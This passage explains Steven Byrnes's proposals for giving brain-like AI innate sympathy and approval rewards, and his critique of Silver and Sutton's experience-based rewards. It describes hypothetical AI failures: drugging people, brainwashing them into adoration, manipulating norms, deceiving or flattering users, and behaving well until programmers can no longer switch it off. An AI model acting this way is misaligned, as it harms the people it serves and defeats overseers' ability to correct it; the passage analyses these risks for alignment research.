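The idea is elegant, but nobody has located the circuit. It predicts that thrill-seekers should care more about status, relative to compassion, than other people do, because someone with low arousal might barely react to a voice across the room but still react to eye contact. Byrnes calls this a weak prediction and says he hasn't checked it.

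A programmer could remove spite by never letting $f$ fall below zero. Byrnes favours this but isn't sure it would work, because the circuit detects feelings in others by their similarity to one's own. An AI that had never felt spite might fail to recognise it in others.

### Why sympathy isn't enough

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes asks what these rewards would do in a powerful AI. He assumes that researchers have built an AI that learns as the brain does, that it is callously indifferent to people, and that rival groups are at most a year or two behind. In this scenario, the programmers ask him what to put in the reward function.

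Sympathy Reward alone would make the AI want people to feel pleasure, and letting them live as they choose is not the most efficient way to achieve that. The AI might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, or kill everyone and fill the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. Hibbard's happy-face maximiser failed in much the same way, although here the AI would be right about what people felt. Byrnes thinks sympathy pushes people in this direction too, for instance towards slipping an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink. Most people would refuse to do that, which he attributes to Approval Reward.

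Approval Reward works through imagination as well as real praise. Maya can enjoy picturing how a person she admires would see her, even if that person is absent or fictional. After enough of this, she takes pride in being a certain kind of person. This pride is about her own conduct, not the state of the world. An agent that only wanted as few lies as possible would tell one lie to prevent two, whereas an agent that took pride in its honesty might not. An AI that was proud of respecting people's wishes would have a reason not to drug them, however much they would enjoy it.

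### An optimist and a pessimist

Even with both rewards, the AI might care about the wrong beings. It could be as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. This may be avoidable, because engineers can already build good detectors for human faces and speech. Byrnes would tune these detectors to people alone and rely on people's own wishes to protect animals, which would build a large moral decision into the detectors.

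The pessimistic view is that detectors only start the process. Sympathy makes suffering unpleasant to think about, so it rewards looking away as well as helping. People also learn to see a sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant or as not really suffering. A capable AI would have the same incentive to look away, and perhaps more control over its own attention.

Byrnes presents the other two problems as a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist. One is that good conduct may depend on a balance of power. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures himself being caught. A vastly superior AI could be certain it would never be caught. If it still wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so they could adore it more.

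The optimist replies that people also try to live up to the standards of Jesus or a cartoon hero, and nobody can gain a cartoon hero's approval by brainwashing him. Byrnes also notices that he hates being caught in a lie that the listener wouldn't mind, yet hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing openly. This suggests he cares about being honest, not just about avoiding blame. The optimist also cites Lee Kuan Yew, who supposedly stayed humble through 30 years in power in Singapore. He is an odd example because his government detained political opponents without trial.

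Sznycer (2019), in *Forms and Functions of the Self-Conscious Emotions*, argues that natural selection shaped pride to raise other people's valuation of us, and shame to limit the damage when they learn something discreditable about us. This gives the pessimist some support, because an AI that had nothing to gain from our good opinion would be outside the conditions in which these emotions evolved. But an emotion can outlast its original function, just as sexual desire persists when people use contraception, an example Soares gives. Byrnes concludes that pride can survive a huge imbalance of power, but only if the designers set it up correctly.

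The remaining worry is that goals about outcomes will slowly displace virtues. An AI that wants hedonium and also respects social norms could gradually change those norms until people accept hedonium. The optimist answers that the AI's pride can also depend on future consequences, so the AI would reject the whole pattern of manipulation. The pessimist considers this cheating, since pride was supposed to be safe because it didn't aim at outcomes.

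The optimist then argues that some intermediate strength of sympathy must be right, because very strong sympathy would overwhelm everything else and very weak sympathy would do nothing. The pessimist half accepts this, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the AI values each unit of human pleasure at $w$. Cheering up one person adds 10 units of pleasure but means a loss of 1 in effort, so the AI does it only if $w$ is above 0.1. Drugging a billion people adds 10 billion units but means a loss of a million in pride, so the AI does it whenever $w$ is above 0.0001. Any sympathy strong enough to produce ordinary kindness is therefore also strong enough to make the AI drug people.

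But if the AI loses 100 in pride for each person it drugs, it refuses for any $w$ below 10, which leaves a wide safe range. Whether a safe strength exists therefore depends on how the AI's pride responds to large-scale wrongs. People often respond badly to scale, since a million victims rarely feel a million times worse than one.

### What should the machine be proud of?

Approval Reward doesn't determine which virtues the AI will value. Byrnes describes two ways that a man might become a proud wine connoisseur. His friends and heroes may admire connoisseurs, or he may love wine, come to admire others who love it, and then want to be like them.

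Byrnes distrusts the first route for an AI. If the AI seeks the approval of a chosen person, Hugh, then his approval is common to all its successes, including those that don't involve honesty. Seeming honest is also easier to learn than being honest, because Hugh reacts to how the AI seems. Models trained on human ratings have a similar incentive to flatter.

The second route could start from an innate dislike of confusion. Byrnes thinks that in some people this grows into pride in finding the truth and explaining it clearly. He would like to build a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" that studies the dangers of advanced AI and tells people what it finds. He admits that this AI would resemble him, and that he expects the plan to fail but likes the alternatives even less.

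To install the rewards, programmers would have to find and label the AI's learned concepts for human emotions, perhaps by inspecting its network after it had watched a lot of video. They would also have to make the AI pay attention to people. Watching videos could then train sympathy, but training approval would need live conversations with people who can judge the AI.

If programmers keep updating the labels, the AI will eventually reach situations, such as those involving new technology, where the labels reward the wrong thing. If they stop, the AI's understanding will change and the old labels will lose their meaning, as "carbon" did in Soares's diamond example. Byrnes leans towards continuing to update, because human brains already have the problem of rewarding the wrong thing in new situations.

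### The dispute with Silver and Sutton

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes argues that researchers should treat the choice of reward as a field of its own. He complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. Yet swapping the +1 for winning and the −1 for losing would make a program like AlphaZero very good at losing.

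In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience. They propose that rewards should come from the results of an agent's actions instead of from experts who judge the actions in advance. For example, someone who has eaten a cake knows more about it than an expert who has only read the recipe. If a user asks for help getting fitter, a neural network would turn the request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's satisfaction would then correct that reward over time, so a little human feedback could guide a lot of independent learning.

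Byrnes replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that a powerful agent could raise the fitness reward by forcing the user to exercise endlessly, or by strapping the user's step counter to a paint shaker. It could also improve the user's sleep with drugs. Programmers usually fix such faults by switching the agent off and changing the reward. Byrnes argues that this will stop working once agents plan well enough to treat the programmers as an obstacle, because such an agent would behave well until the programmers could no longer stop it.

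According to The Decoder, Silver and Sutton also make a case for safety, suggesting that agents in the real world could learn to notice unintended consequences, that user feedback could refine the rewards, and that slow processes such as medical trials would limit the pace of progress. These protections are reasonable against an agent that makes honest mistakes but much weaker against one that gains from misleading its user. A reward based on user satisfaction gives an agent that incentive, as Carroll and colleagues showed with Bob and the conspiracy theories.

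Byrnes's deeper objection is that a reward based on outward behaviour can punish only the lies that somebody detects, even if the designer intends to punish them all. Sympathy Reward depends instead on what the agent believes, so an agent that secretly hurt Tom would know it had, and would find that unpleasant. This is an advantage, though it gives the agent a reason to deceive itself instead.

### Upbringing, reinforcement and imitation

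No one appears to have tested the full proposal in a working system. Byrnes intends it for a kind of AI he calls hypothetical, and he says it is far from a finished plan. The work with food-sharing agents tested only a simple mechanism related to Sympathy Reward, and nothing like pride.

One objection is that upbringing and culture shape much of what people value. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have passed on norms since early in human history. This fits Approval Reward well, but it also means that the reward makes people want to please others, and the norms they adopt depend on what those others approve of. The children whose caregivers valued *simpatía* may have had the same innate rewards as the other children.

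Byrnes drew a similar complaint when he contrasted a person who learns to drive in about a week with the 15 years and $5 billion of work on self-driving cars. A reader replied that the person has already spent more than a decade around cars, and that engineers have spent a century adapting roads to human abilities. Byrnes accepts that culture matters and that an AI wouldn't grow up in a human body or at human speed, but he attributes much of the difference between adults' motives to genes.

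Another objection is that the brain may not be a reinforcement learner. Byrnes agrees that this is controversial and says it depends on the definition. The brain isn't one if the term covers only the algorithms that AI researchers use today, but it is if the term covers anything that tends to repeat actions that turned out well. The broad definition is enough to show that innate rewards shape motives, but not that an AI built on the same principles would ruthlessly maximise pleasure. The mouse experiments on habit also suggest that some of the brain's teaching signals don't depend on reward.

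Language models raise a different doubt, because they learned to behave in fairly human ways mainly by imitating human text, without social instincts built into a reward function. Byrnes accepts that when such a model acts kindly, people can be reasonably confident that it isn't hiding complete indifference, but he argues that this confidence doesn't extend to agents that learn mainly from reward. He argues that people imitate others only when they want to, whereas a model trained on text imitates automatically. He also sees worse behaviour appearing as developers add more reinforcement learning.

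If language models can keep gaining abilities without losing what they learned from human writing, designers may never need an artificial version of Maya's reaction to Tom. But as another of Byrnes's readers pointed out, reinforcement learning already selects which behaviours learned from text a model shows. On that view, developers are already designing reward functions, and Byrnes's question about what to put in them applies now.
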